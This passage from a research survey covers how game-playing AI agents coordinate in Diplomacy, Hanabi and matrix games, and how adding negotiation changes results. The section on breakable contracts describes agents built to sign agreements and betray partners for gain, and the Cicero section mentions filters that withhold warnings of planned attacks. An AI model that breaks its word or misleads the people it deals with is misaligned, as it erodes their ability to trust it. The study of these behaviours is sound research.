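Cross-play results among programs may also poorly predict how well those programs will coordinate with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check this directly and describes a planned trial with 100 participants.

### DORA learns Diplomacy without human games

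In Diplomacy, the clearest cross-play evidence comes from DORA, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained entirely by self-play. DORA has two neural networks. One proposes orders and the other estimates each power's final score. Both start out random, and they improve together as DORA repeats this loop:

1. The first network proposes sets of orders for each power, and DORA keeps the likeliest ones.
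2. DORA looks for an equilibrium among these orders with regret matching, as SearchBot does. The second network scores the position that each combination of orders leads to.
3. DORA searches for good orders that the first network missed. It takes a promising set of orders, picks a place on the map and gives random new orders to the units around it. If the best variation does better than the current equilibrium, DORA adds it to the list and recalculates.
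4. DORA plays the equilibrium orders, with an occasional random choice from the list. It trains the first network to propose the equilibrium orders and the second to predict the scores they lead to.

The third step matters because a crucial set of orders can be hard to find. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which France is doing well unless Austria finds one of only two sets of orders. Random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries.

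DORA's first test was a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria on the usual map. Against top human players, who could practice against it beforehand, DORA won all 13 games as Austria. It averaged 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side.

DORA didn't need to know its opponents' conventions, because in a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least the equilibrium score on average, whatever the opponent does. So it doesn't matter which equilibrium the opponent has learned. DORA only approximated an equilibrium. A program trained to exploit it won about 90% of the time, but the human experts found no such weakness.

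The seven-player game went very differently:

| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

The average score in a seven-player game is 14.3%. The same program trained both DORAs, but neither beat that average when it played against six copies of the other. If one were simply better at Diplomacy, it should have done so. When the lone DORA scored 7.5%, the six others averaged 15.4%.

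Bakhtin and colleagues think the runs settled on different equilibria. Suppose, for example, that France has an army in Burgundy and Italy has one in Tyrolia, both next to a German army in Munich. They can take Munich if one attacks and the other supports the attack. If both attack, or if each supports an attack the other doesn't make, no army moves. "Burgundy attacks" and "Tyrolia attacks" both work as conventions, but a French player who has learned one can't take Munich with an Italian player who has learned the other.

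Conventions may not fully explain the scores. A single DORA playing with unfamiliar agents also reaches positions that never came up in its training, where its networks may make mistakes, and there were only two runs to compare. Under either explanation, DORA's excellent results with its own copies were no guide to how it would do with other players.

Starting with data from human games made a large difference. When Bakhtin and colleagues began a similar training process with networks that imitated people, the resulting agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs.

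### Hanabi and other-play

Researchers have mostly looked for remedies in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test of how well agents reason about each other's beliefs and intentions. Players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they must play the cards in each of five colors in order from 1 to 5, and they score a point for each card, up to 25. Three wrong plays end the game, usually with a score of zero.

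On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a color or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. This uses up the turn and one of eight shared tokens, which players mostly regain by discarding. The rules require hints to be true. A hint is therefore closer to a support order in Diplomacy than to cheap talk.

Players can give hints a second meaning by convention. If my partner and I both hint a card's color only when it is ready to play, "green" also means "play this." A partner who doesn't know the convention learns only that the card is green.

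Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced along with the lever game, tries to stop agents from learning arbitrary conventions. The agent still practices with a copy of itself, but the training program randomly relabels what the copy sees, in ways that leave the game unchanged. If *J* is the score and *φ* is a relabeling, the two methods differ as follows:

- self-play maximizes *J*(player 1, player 2)
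- other-play maximizes the average of *J*(player 1, *φ*(player 2)) over all the relabelings

In the lever game, *φ* shuffles the nine equal levers, so the agent and its copy can no longer coordinate on one of them. Pulling one of those levers therefore earns only 0.11 on average, even in training. The tenth lever still earns 0.9, so the agent learns to pull it.

In Hanabi, *φ* shuffles the colors. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents by each of four methods:

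| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With practice at judging which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score about the same in self-play, so those scores alone don't show which methods work better. Agents trained by ordinary self-play had learned codes that outsiders couldn't read. One agent hinted a certain color to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Other-play helped a lot, and so did teaching the agents to judge whether a card was playable, which encouraged them to rely on what they knew.

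Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages include points scored in games where they lost all three lives, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The trial was small and none of the participants was an expert, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

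Relabeling removes only some arbitrary conventions. The convention "any color hint means play your fifth card" still works when the colors are shuffled, and one of the other-play agents had learned it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler example, in which two players choose between two equal levers twice. If they happen to match the first time, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan is optimal under other-play, but the players will fail to match if one repeats and the other switches.

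### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, go further and stop the agent from reading anything into its partner's past moves. During training, the agent interprets each past move as though the partner had chosen it at random, but assumes that everyone will play sensibly from then on. A random player would be just as likely to hint "green" whether or not the card was playable, so the agent learns from the hint only that the card is green.

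A small game shows why the agent treats the past and the future differently. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. They earn 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and earn half a point.

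Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code. About half learn that it means cat and half that it means dog, so agents trained separately score +10 or −10 when paired, averaging roughly zero. An off-belief agent treats the light as uninformative about the animal. Alice therefore gives up 5 points to remove the barrier, expecting Bob to guess correctly once he can see the animal, and they score 10 − 5 = 5. If she also expected Bob's next move to be random, she would have no reason to remove the barrier and would end the game for 1 point.

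Hu and colleagues can then repeat the process. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as though a level 1 agent had made them, and so on. In turn-based games, each level has only one solution in theory, so separate runs should arrive at the same conventions. The Hanabi scores were close to this ideal:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With an agent that favors color hints | With an agent that imitates people |
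|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The level 1 agents scored nearly 21 points together without any conventions. The agents in the other-play row did well with one another because they had all come to use number hints to mean "play this card," but they did badly with a partner that used colors. Cross-play can therefore be a misleading test, since agents can score well because every run of the same program picks up the same habit.

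Off-belief learning no longer guarantees a single solution when players move simultaneously, as in Diplomacy. In a one-step game where two players only have to make the same choice, it is no different from self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest training the agents as if one player moved first, with the move hidden from the other. But the result can depend on who goes first, so separate developers would have to agree on the order.

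Off-belief agents also can't adopt a new convention in the middle of a game, which people often do. If a partner gives the same unusual hint three times and means the same thing each time, a person will probably learn what it means.

### Agents with human-like partners

It's expensive to test every new agent with people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore trained substitutes for human Hanabi players on more than 100,000 two-player games. They keep the substitutes on their own server, so that developers can't train against them, and have released only 1,858 of the two-player games. These were the first results:

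| Agent | Human games used in training | Average score with the human substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to an imitation of people | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 |

Off-belief learning beat every method that used the small set of human games. But when Dizdarević and colleagues trained the best-response agent on their full collection, it scored 22.59. Human games therefore seem to be the better resource if there are enough of them, but apparently nobody had yet found a good way to use only a couple of thousand.

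DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model with no special Hanabi training, averaged 5.43 points in the same test, or 9.91 when given a description of the human players' conventions. Those figures come from only 100 games and a model that others have long since surpassed.

The substitutes for human players chose the same move as the human 63% of the time in two-player games they hadn't seen in training. Dizdarević and colleagues say the real validation would be to have people play with the substitutes.

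### When the levers have names

Language models can interpret words, so they could use the names of things to coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tried this with the cat-and-dog game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In one match, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice turned on the light to mean "cat," and GPT-5.2 as Bob took it to mean "dog." Each model described its own reading as the usual or natural one, although Gemini had noted in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary.

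The names did help in one very small game, where the models wrote programs to play and nearly all the programs used the same alphabetical code. But in a similar game where a different code scored higher, some programs chose that code and others the alphabetical one, so they coordinated less well. Alphabetical order is also a fragile convention because it can change with the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Katze* comes after *Hund* in German.

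Hayler and colleagues also told the models that they were playing with an identical copy of themselves. A model that consistently saw the same code as the natural one could then have used it to score 10. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, but it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to work out which animal it was.

More capable models didn't reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe solution that several larger models missed, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2.

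When given a short written rule to avoid any signal they could swap for an equivalent one, the models consistently took the safe 5 points. The rule made failures less common in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made the models too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played. Developers would still have to coordinate in advance to adopt the same rule.

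### Staying close to human play

If the partners are people, an agent can instead learn the conventions that people already use. Jacob and colleagues' search method, called piKL, does this with its penalty for departing from the imitation policy. Bakhtin and colleagues write the agent's utility as

utility = expected score − *λ* × *D*(*π*, *τ*)

Here *π* is the agent's own policy and *τ* is the human-like one. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions *a* of *π*(*a*) × ln(*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)). It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the agent favors actions that people rarely choose. *λ* sets the weight on *D*.

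If *Q*(*a*) is the expected score of an action, the policy that maximizes this utility chooses each action with a probability proportional to

*τ*(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*)

Suppose people in France's position support a neighbor 90% of the time and attack it 10% of the time. Supporting the neighbor gives France an expected score of 20%. In one version of the example, attacking would raise this to 25%, and in another only to 20.1%:

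| *λ* | Chance of attacking for a gain of 5 points | Chance of attacking for a gain of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.5% | 10.1% |
| 0.01 | 94.3% | 10.9% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% | 23.2% |
| 0.0001 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With *λ* at 0.01, France nearly always attacks for the large gain and mostly sticks to human habits when the gain is tiny. This is sensible because a difference of 0.1 points may just be an error in the agent's estimate.

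Diplodocus, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues built in 2022, uses several values of *λ* because some people play mostly by habit, others look hard for the best move, and the agent isn't told which are which. When it plans a turn, it repeatedly draws a *λ* for each player from the four values in the table. In the example, if the scores stayed fixed, it would give a neighbor about a 77% chance of attacking for the large gain and 36% for the small one. Diplodocus chooses its own moves with the lowest value, 0.0001, so it follows human habits less closely than it predicts others will. The exception is the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to keep its openings varied and human-like.

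Bakhtin and colleagues trained Diplodocus with DORA's loop, but replaced regret matching with this search and kept the human-like policy fixed throughout. Without the penalty, an agent that started from human play drifted away from it, became worse at predicting people's orders and scored far lower among human-like agents.

### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 silent games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which power it had. The organizers paid people by the hour instead of by result, to discourage them from colluding. Two versions of Diplodocus took part, trained with different values of *λ*. The other agents were DORA and BRBot, which learned the best response to an imitation of people:

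| Agent | Games | Average score | Standard error (percentage points) | Rank among the 43 participants with at least five games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 | 32 |

The ranks come from ratings that also adjust for the strength of the opponents and the power each participant played. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the error margins are large, and the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Diplodocus-High leads BRBot by 4 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference (about 5.7 points), so the results don't clearly separate the two. Its 14-point lead over DORA is nearly three times the standard error of that difference. The tournament is therefore fairly good evidence that training on human games helps, but weak evidence that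 piKL uses them better than BRBot does.

The agents differed more clearly in games among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. But five of the eight programs in the pool used the same kind of search as Diplodocus, which probably helped it.

The three experts who commented on BRBot also reviewed the other agents' games, without knowing which agent was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with. But they disagreed sharply about the details, with one calling Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional and another calling it very weak. The expert who praised it also noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes before its friendly signals had worked. The third liked Diplodocus-High's signals but said that it kept proposing the same alliance to players who had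 already refused.

The experts' comments on DORA fit the idea that it had learned the wrong conventions. One thought its signaling supports were "pretty good" but that it misjudged how people would react. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack, and it didn't allow for players who wanted revenge.

### The same idea in Hanabi

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, applied piKL to Hanabi. They used it to model players of different skill levels, trained an agent to respond well to those models, and ran a further search during play to avoid disastrous mistakes. They then recruited 56 people, turned off the chat, and had each of them play with a human expert, with this agent and with a simpler best-response agent:

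| Participants | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With the piKL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| The 14 who called themselves experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Both agents did better than the human experts with this mixed group, although the difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance. But experts did better with other experts than with either agent. Hu and colleagues think this is because experts have converged on a few well-known sets of conventions, which they can recognize in each other's play. Copies of DORA have the same advantage when they play together.

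In a second trial, experts played more than 100 games with each agent and averaged 22.23 points with the piKL agent and 21.21 with the simpler one. The difference is suggestive but not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.097).

### What each approach requires

| Approach | What developers need | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play | A list of the game's symmetries | Some arbitrary conventions survive relabeling |
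| Off-belief learning | The same starting assumption, and an agreed order if moves are simultaneous | Agents can't pick up a partner's new convention during a game |
| Staying close to human play | A large collection of human games | Partners may not play like the people in the collection |

Other-play relies on symmetries like those among the nine levers or Hanabi's five colors, so it would be of little use in Diplomacy, where no two powers have equivalent positions. Diplomacy's simultaneous orders are a problem for off-belief learning. Both methods also assume that the players share a single score, so neither accounts for an ally who understands the signal and attacks anyway.

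Hu and colleagues needed about 240,000 human Hanabi games, and they call this need for data the main limitation of their method. Diplomacy has a large archive because people have played it online for years, but a new task may have none. If an agent's partners are other programs, learning human habits helps only if those programs have learned them too.

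## The same Diplomacy agents with messages added

Conventions learned from human games help silent agents coordinate. To test how much better such agents would do if they could talk, researchers have taken agents built for the silent game and added a way to negotiate, ranging from formal contracts to ordinary English.

### Contracts between silent agents

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with agents trained for silent play with Anthony and colleagues' method. They froze the neural networks, so the agents learned nothing new, and let some agents make agreements in pairs before each turn. Negotiators and silent agents used the same networks and chose their orders by sampled best response, so any difference between them came from the agreements.

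They tested two protocols, or sets of rules for reaching an agreement:

- **Mutual Proposal.** The only possible contract is peace for one turn. It takes effect if both agents propose it. Neither may then move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply center the other owns, or help anyone else do so. An agent can be at peace with several others at once.
- **Propose-Choose.** Each agent offers every other agent one contract, which lists all the orders that both will give that turn. Each agent then chooses one of the contracts it has offered or received, and a contract takes effect only if both sides choose it. An agent can therefore have only one partner per turn, and has to compete for it.

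France decides whether to propose a peace contract to Germany by simulating the next turn with and without the contract. A network estimates France's chance of winning from each resulting position, and France proposes the contract if its average chance is higher with it.

In Propose-Choose there are far too many possible contracts to check, so the agent samples some promising orders for both sides and combines them. It then ranks the combinations using the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the two sides' gains over having no deal. Here is an invented example in which France and Germany would each have a 14% chance of winning without a deal:

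| Deal | France's chance | Germany's chance | Product of gains | Product if Germany could get 16% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 15% | 6 × 1 = 6 | 0 |
| B | 17% | 17% | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| C | 15.5% | 18.5% | 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75 | 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 |

Deal A has the highest total, but Germany gains so little that it might well choose another partner. Deal B has the highest product. If Germany could get 16% by dealing with Italy instead, deal A would leave Germany worse off and deal C would rank first. The agents estimate these outside options by simulating the deals that other pairs might make.

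Kramár and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each mix of negotiators and silent agents. The negotiators' advantage grew as more of them took part. In the mixes where the advantage was largest, a negotiator won 1.56 times as often as a silent agent under Mutual Proposal and 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose.

Negotiators can win more often only if other agents win less often. Suppose the ratio of 2.49 comes from games with six negotiators and one silent agent, and that the win rates add up to 100%. Each negotiator then wins about 15.6% of the time, barely above the 14.3% average for seven players, while the silent agent wins only 6.3%. If all seven could negotiate, the average would still be 14.3%. The experiment therefore measures how much an agent loses when others can make agreements and it can't. A no-press rule silences everybody, so no player has this disadvantage.

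The contracts were also binding, so this first gain did not come from cheap talk. If Germany agreed to support France into Burgundy, France knew which order Germany would give and that Germany would give it. With cheap talk, Germany could tell France which order it would give, but France would still have to decide whether to believe it.

### When agents can break their contracts

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their agreements. Their "Simple Deviator" signs contracts and then chooses its orders as if it hadn't. The "Conditional Deviator" assumes its partner will keep the contract and breaks its own side whenever it expects to gain.

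Suppose Germany agrees to move its army from Munich to Silesia while the French army in Burgundy stays put. If France is a Conditional Deviator, it can use the agreement to move into Munich, which Germany will have left empty. Against negotiators that always kept their word, Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as those negotiators did.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defenses. "Binary Negotiators" refuse any further agreements with an agent that has broken a contract with them. "Sanctioning Agents" go further and try to hurt the offender for the rest of the game, by choosing the orders that maximize

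own chance of winning − *α* × offender's chance of winning

With *α* = 1, the value in the main experiments, a Sanctioning Agent gives equal weight to lowering the offender's chance of winning and raising its own. For example, if Germany is sanctioning France, and one set of orders gives Germany an 18% chance and France 20%, while another gives them 16% and 12%, Germany chooses the second because it lowers France's chance by 8 points and its own by only 2.

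Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the advantage of Conditional Deviators and sometimes eliminated it. Sanctioning Agents did even better, and won more often than the deviators whenever there were more Sanctioning Agents than deviators.

A smarter deviator might wait for the right moment. The "Learned Deviator" keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and its partners are too weak to retaliate much. Kramár and colleagues searched for the best thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents:

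| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the Learned Deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent, over all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The Learned Deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, but it was probably already strong when it broke the contract. Over all games, it gained almost nothing by waiting for the right moment to break one.

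Silent players can retaliate too, but they often can't be sure they were betrayed. A Sanctioning Agent only has to compare its partner's orders with the contract to find out. Even an unenforced agreement can make retaliation more accurate, as long as it specifies what each side will do.

Honesty in these experiments still depended partly on how the researchers programmed the agents. Sanctioning Agents always kept their own contracts and punished offenders even when doing so hurt their own results. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of these agents was close to, but not at, an equilibrium, because agents free to change their behavior might start cheating or stop punishing. They suggest that playing repeatedly with the same opponents, or tracking reputations, could make cooperation more stable.

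### How Cicero connects talk to plans

Meta's agent Cicero negotiates with people in English, and nothing it agrees to is binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how they joined a planner to a language model by means of "intents." An intent is a set of planned orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Cicero works roughly like this:

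1. A model trained on human games predicts every player's orders from the board and from Cicero's conversations.
2. The planner refines these predictions with piKL, the search method that balances expected score against human habits. It does this separately for each opponent, because France can't react to a private conversation between Cicero and Austria.
3. Cicero chooses the orders that do best against the predicted ones, with a slight preference for orders that fit what it has said.
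4. For the player it is writing to, it considers the orders that player is likely to give and picks the ones that would help Cicero most. Together with Cicero's own orders, these form the intent.
5. The language model writes a message to match the intent. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would probably hurt Cicero, for instance by warning somebody of an attack.

Cicero updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version when the turn ends.

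In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England an end to their fighting. If England agrees to withdraw its fleet from the English Channel, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will do so and pulls back its own fleet. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack and stays on guard. If England agrees on condition that France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies in place, because its planner estimates that moving them would make it too vulnerable.

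Cicero evaluates such offers without a separate lie detector, by predicting what people usually do after a similar conversation and calculating whether the other player would gain by doing something else.

### What Cicero took from silent agents

Most of this planning comes from research on the silent game. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain that the network estimating Cicero's score takes the board and recent orders as input, but none of the messages. They trained it by self-play without conversations, because simulating them would have taken too much computation.

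They did have to change the training to account for people making plans in private. The old method treated each player's orders as independent of the others', while the new one learned which orders tend to occur together in human games. Networks trained the new way did better against agents that coordinated and worse among agents that acted independently. The value of a position therefore depends partly on whether the other players can coordinate. For example, two hostile neighbors may be a serious threat to France only if they can arrange a joint attack.

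### Cicero's results with people

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its 82 opponents were not told that an AI was in their games. It averaged a sum-of-squares score of 25.8%, against 12.4% for the other players, and ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

The league result showed that Cicero was a strong player, but not that its messages were the reason, since Bakhtin and colleagues didn't enter a silent version. Diplodocus, a closely related agent, had averaged 26% to 27% in silent games with people. An agent can clearly reach this level without talking, but the opponents were different, so the scores don't prove that talking added nothing.

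The orders give better evidence about the messages. Brown and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders in the league games with those it had planned before any conversation that turn, and with those a leading no-press agent would have given in the same positions. Cicero's final orders included more effective and better coordinated supports for other players than either alternative. Pairs of people still coordinated better than Cicero.

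This comparison holds the position fixed, unlike the statistics on human games under different press rules. It may still exaggerate the benefit of talking. For example, if Germany attacked Belgium because Cicero had offered support, a silent agent would get no credit for supporting the different move Germany would have made without messages. The comparison does show that conversation changed Cicero's orders in a way that fitted its neighbors' plans.

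### When silence looks hostile

Brown and colleagues also ran 280 games for each pairing of programs, with one agent facing six copies of another. In some pairings, the six copies were imitation agents that talked and played like people but didn't plan. Silent agents did poorly against them, even with excellent strategy.

The content of the talking agents' messages hardly seemed to matter. Their scores closely tracked the number of messages they sent. Removing the intents or the filters did not lower scores and sometimes raised them, because the agent could then send more messages. Brown and colleagues explain that in human games, players who exchange many friendly messages also tend to treat each other well. The imitation agents had learned this pattern, so anyone could win them over by chatting. Sending more messages to Cicero had almost no effect.

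An agent that stays silent when everyone else is talking may therefore look unfriendly. In a no-press game, nobody can conclude anything from a neighbor's silence, so putting one silent agent among talkers is a poor way to find out what would happen if nobody could talk.

### More victories, less persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested directly how much Cicero's messages contributed. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and four played silently. There were three kinds of messages, with 60 games for each:

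- ordinary Cicero messages
- only those messages that discussed moves or other game actions
- random messages from old human games

The kind of message made little difference. Agents using messages about game actions did best, but they earned only 0.2 more supply centers than agents using random messages, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

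Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins mainly through tactics. These games support that view, but less strongly than they appear to. The reported estimates compare useful messages with random ones, not with silence. The interval also includes a gain of 0.9 centers, nearly a fifth of the 4.9 average. And copies of Cicero share a model of human play, as SearchBot's copies do, so messages could help much more between players who don't know each other's habits.

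The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew they were playing with an AI but not which powers it controlled. Cicero won 20 of the games. Since it filled 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally good. Cicero averaged 7.9 centers as Austria, while people averaged 1.0. As Italy, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people 3.9.

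To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of talks. For Cicero, they used the plans it calculated internally. They also trained a program on 8,878 hand-labeled messages and sentences to identify the moves mentioned in a message. If Germany planned to enter the North Sea but went to Sweden after England suggested it, that counted as England persuading Germany. A move that a player promised but didn't order counted as a broken commitment.

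| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that changed the recipient's orders | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People persuaded one another about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them, perhaps partly because they distrusted it. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, although Cicero seems to have broken its word less often than people did. By their own account, people also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to each other. By the end of a game they could identify Cicero fairly reliably. The people in the earlier league had not been warned about Cicero, so it may have been more persuasive there.

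The measure of persuasion also misses much of what messages can do. Cicero looks for suggestions that the other player is already likely to follow. If Germany was going to move to Sweden anyway, a message from England about the move doesn't change what Germany does. But England can still use it to tell Germany to expect support, much as a player in a stag hunt can reassure a partner who already wants to hunt stag.

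The figures for broken commitments are less reliable than those for persuasion. In a sample of nearly 4,800 messages, experts confirmed only 20 of the 39 broken commitments that the program reported. The program also couldn't detect false promises of alliance that mentioned no particular move.

### Why a channel may not help

Programs that negotiate with formal proposals have sometimes gained nothing from it. *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (de Jonge et al., 2018) reports on competitions held in 2017 and 2018, in which no negotiating program did significantly better than a baseline that didn't negotiate. In separate experiments, de Jonge and colleagues found that forming coalitions and coordinating moves were essential parts of the game, so the entrants had something to gain from negotiating but failed to get it.

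The studies ask rather different questions about adding a channel:

| Test | Channel | What the test compares | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues, first test | Binding contracts | Negotiators and silent agents in the same game | The advantage of access to enforceable plans |
| Kramár and colleagues, later tests | Contracts that agents can break | Agents that cheat and agents that don't | Whether retaliation keeps agreements honest |
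| Competitions of 2017 and 2018 | Formal proposals | Negotiating programs and a silent baseline | Whether a particular way of negotiating improves play |
| Cicero's league games | English | Cicero and people | The strength of the whole agent |
| Cicero's orders before and after talking | English | Two sets of orders for the same position | Whether conversation improves coordination within a turn |
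| Wongkamjan and colleagues, Cicero-only games | English or random messages | Different kinds of messages | Whether their content matters among copies |

Kramár's agents could estimate what a deal was worth to both sides, and the contract bound both to carry it out. A program with only a message channel would have neither advantage. Without the estimates, France can't tell whether German support into Burgundy is worth more than an Italian promise to stay out of Marseille. Without the contract, France has to judge whether Germany will give the support it promised, and must still change its own orders to use it.

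An agent can do much of this work with the tools it already uses in no-press play. Kramár's negotiators used the same networks to evaluate contracts and to choose moves, and Cicero rejected England's third offer because its planner calculated that the armies were needed where they were. Better no-press play can therefore make an agent a better negotiator, so it is hard to tell from a winning score how much the messages contributed.

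## Language-model agents with messages switched off

With language models, researchers can run the same agents through thousands of short games, take away the messages and see what changes. But agents can fail to coordinate in silence for different reasons. In the earlier example, the French army in Burgundy and the Italian army in Tyrolia could capture Munich together. The agent playing France may not notice the opportunity, which is poor strategy. It may notice but order an attack when Italy has ordered one too, because they have no shared convention. Or it may start working with Italy and then change course every turn for no good reason, which is unstable choice. Messages could help with all three problems, so if cooperation rises when messages are allowed, that doesn't by itself show which problem the agents had.

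### Switching back and forth

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, from September 2026, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari tested four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model played with a copy of itself for ten rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. In every round both agents chose A or B, with these payoffs:

| Game | Both A | A against B | B against A | Both B |
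|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Snowdrift (another name for Chicken) | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmony | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Harmony is a useful check, because A pays more whatever the other agent does. The agents have no conflict and nothing to guess.

Each prompt showed the payoffs but not the name of the game, and described the situation either neutrally or as a business, environmental, social, team or international matter. For each combination of model, game and description, 100 pairs of agents played in silence, and in another 100 pairs both agents sent one sentence before each choice, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

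Lorè and colleagues measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next, which it could do up to nine times in ten rounds. On average, silent agents switched 63.8% of the time and agents with messages 18.9%.

Among the silent agents, 91.5% of those running Qwen 2.5 and 83.2% of those running Granite 3.3 alternated between A and B, switching at all nine transitions. An agent that chooses A with the same probability *p* in every round, whatever happened before, switches with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/2, so independent random choices can't explain a switching rate above 50%. An agent that tossed a fair coin each round would switch at all nine transitions about once in 512 games.

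Even in Harmony, both copies of Qwen alternated from start to finish in 591 of 600 silent pairs, mostly in step, with both choosing A and then both choosing B. Alternating in step earns each agent 2.5 points a round, while choosing A every time would earn 5. The copies can't have been imitating each other, because two imitators who start with the same action never switch.

Lorè and colleagues suggest that the instability could arise simply because the models tend not to repeat their last action. Testing this would require changing how the prompt presents earlier rounds, which they didn't do. The instability may therefore come partly from the format of the experiment.

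Two of the four models account for most of the average effect:

| Model | Switching in silence | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.4% | 11.3% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 91.7% | 18.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0% | 17.5% |

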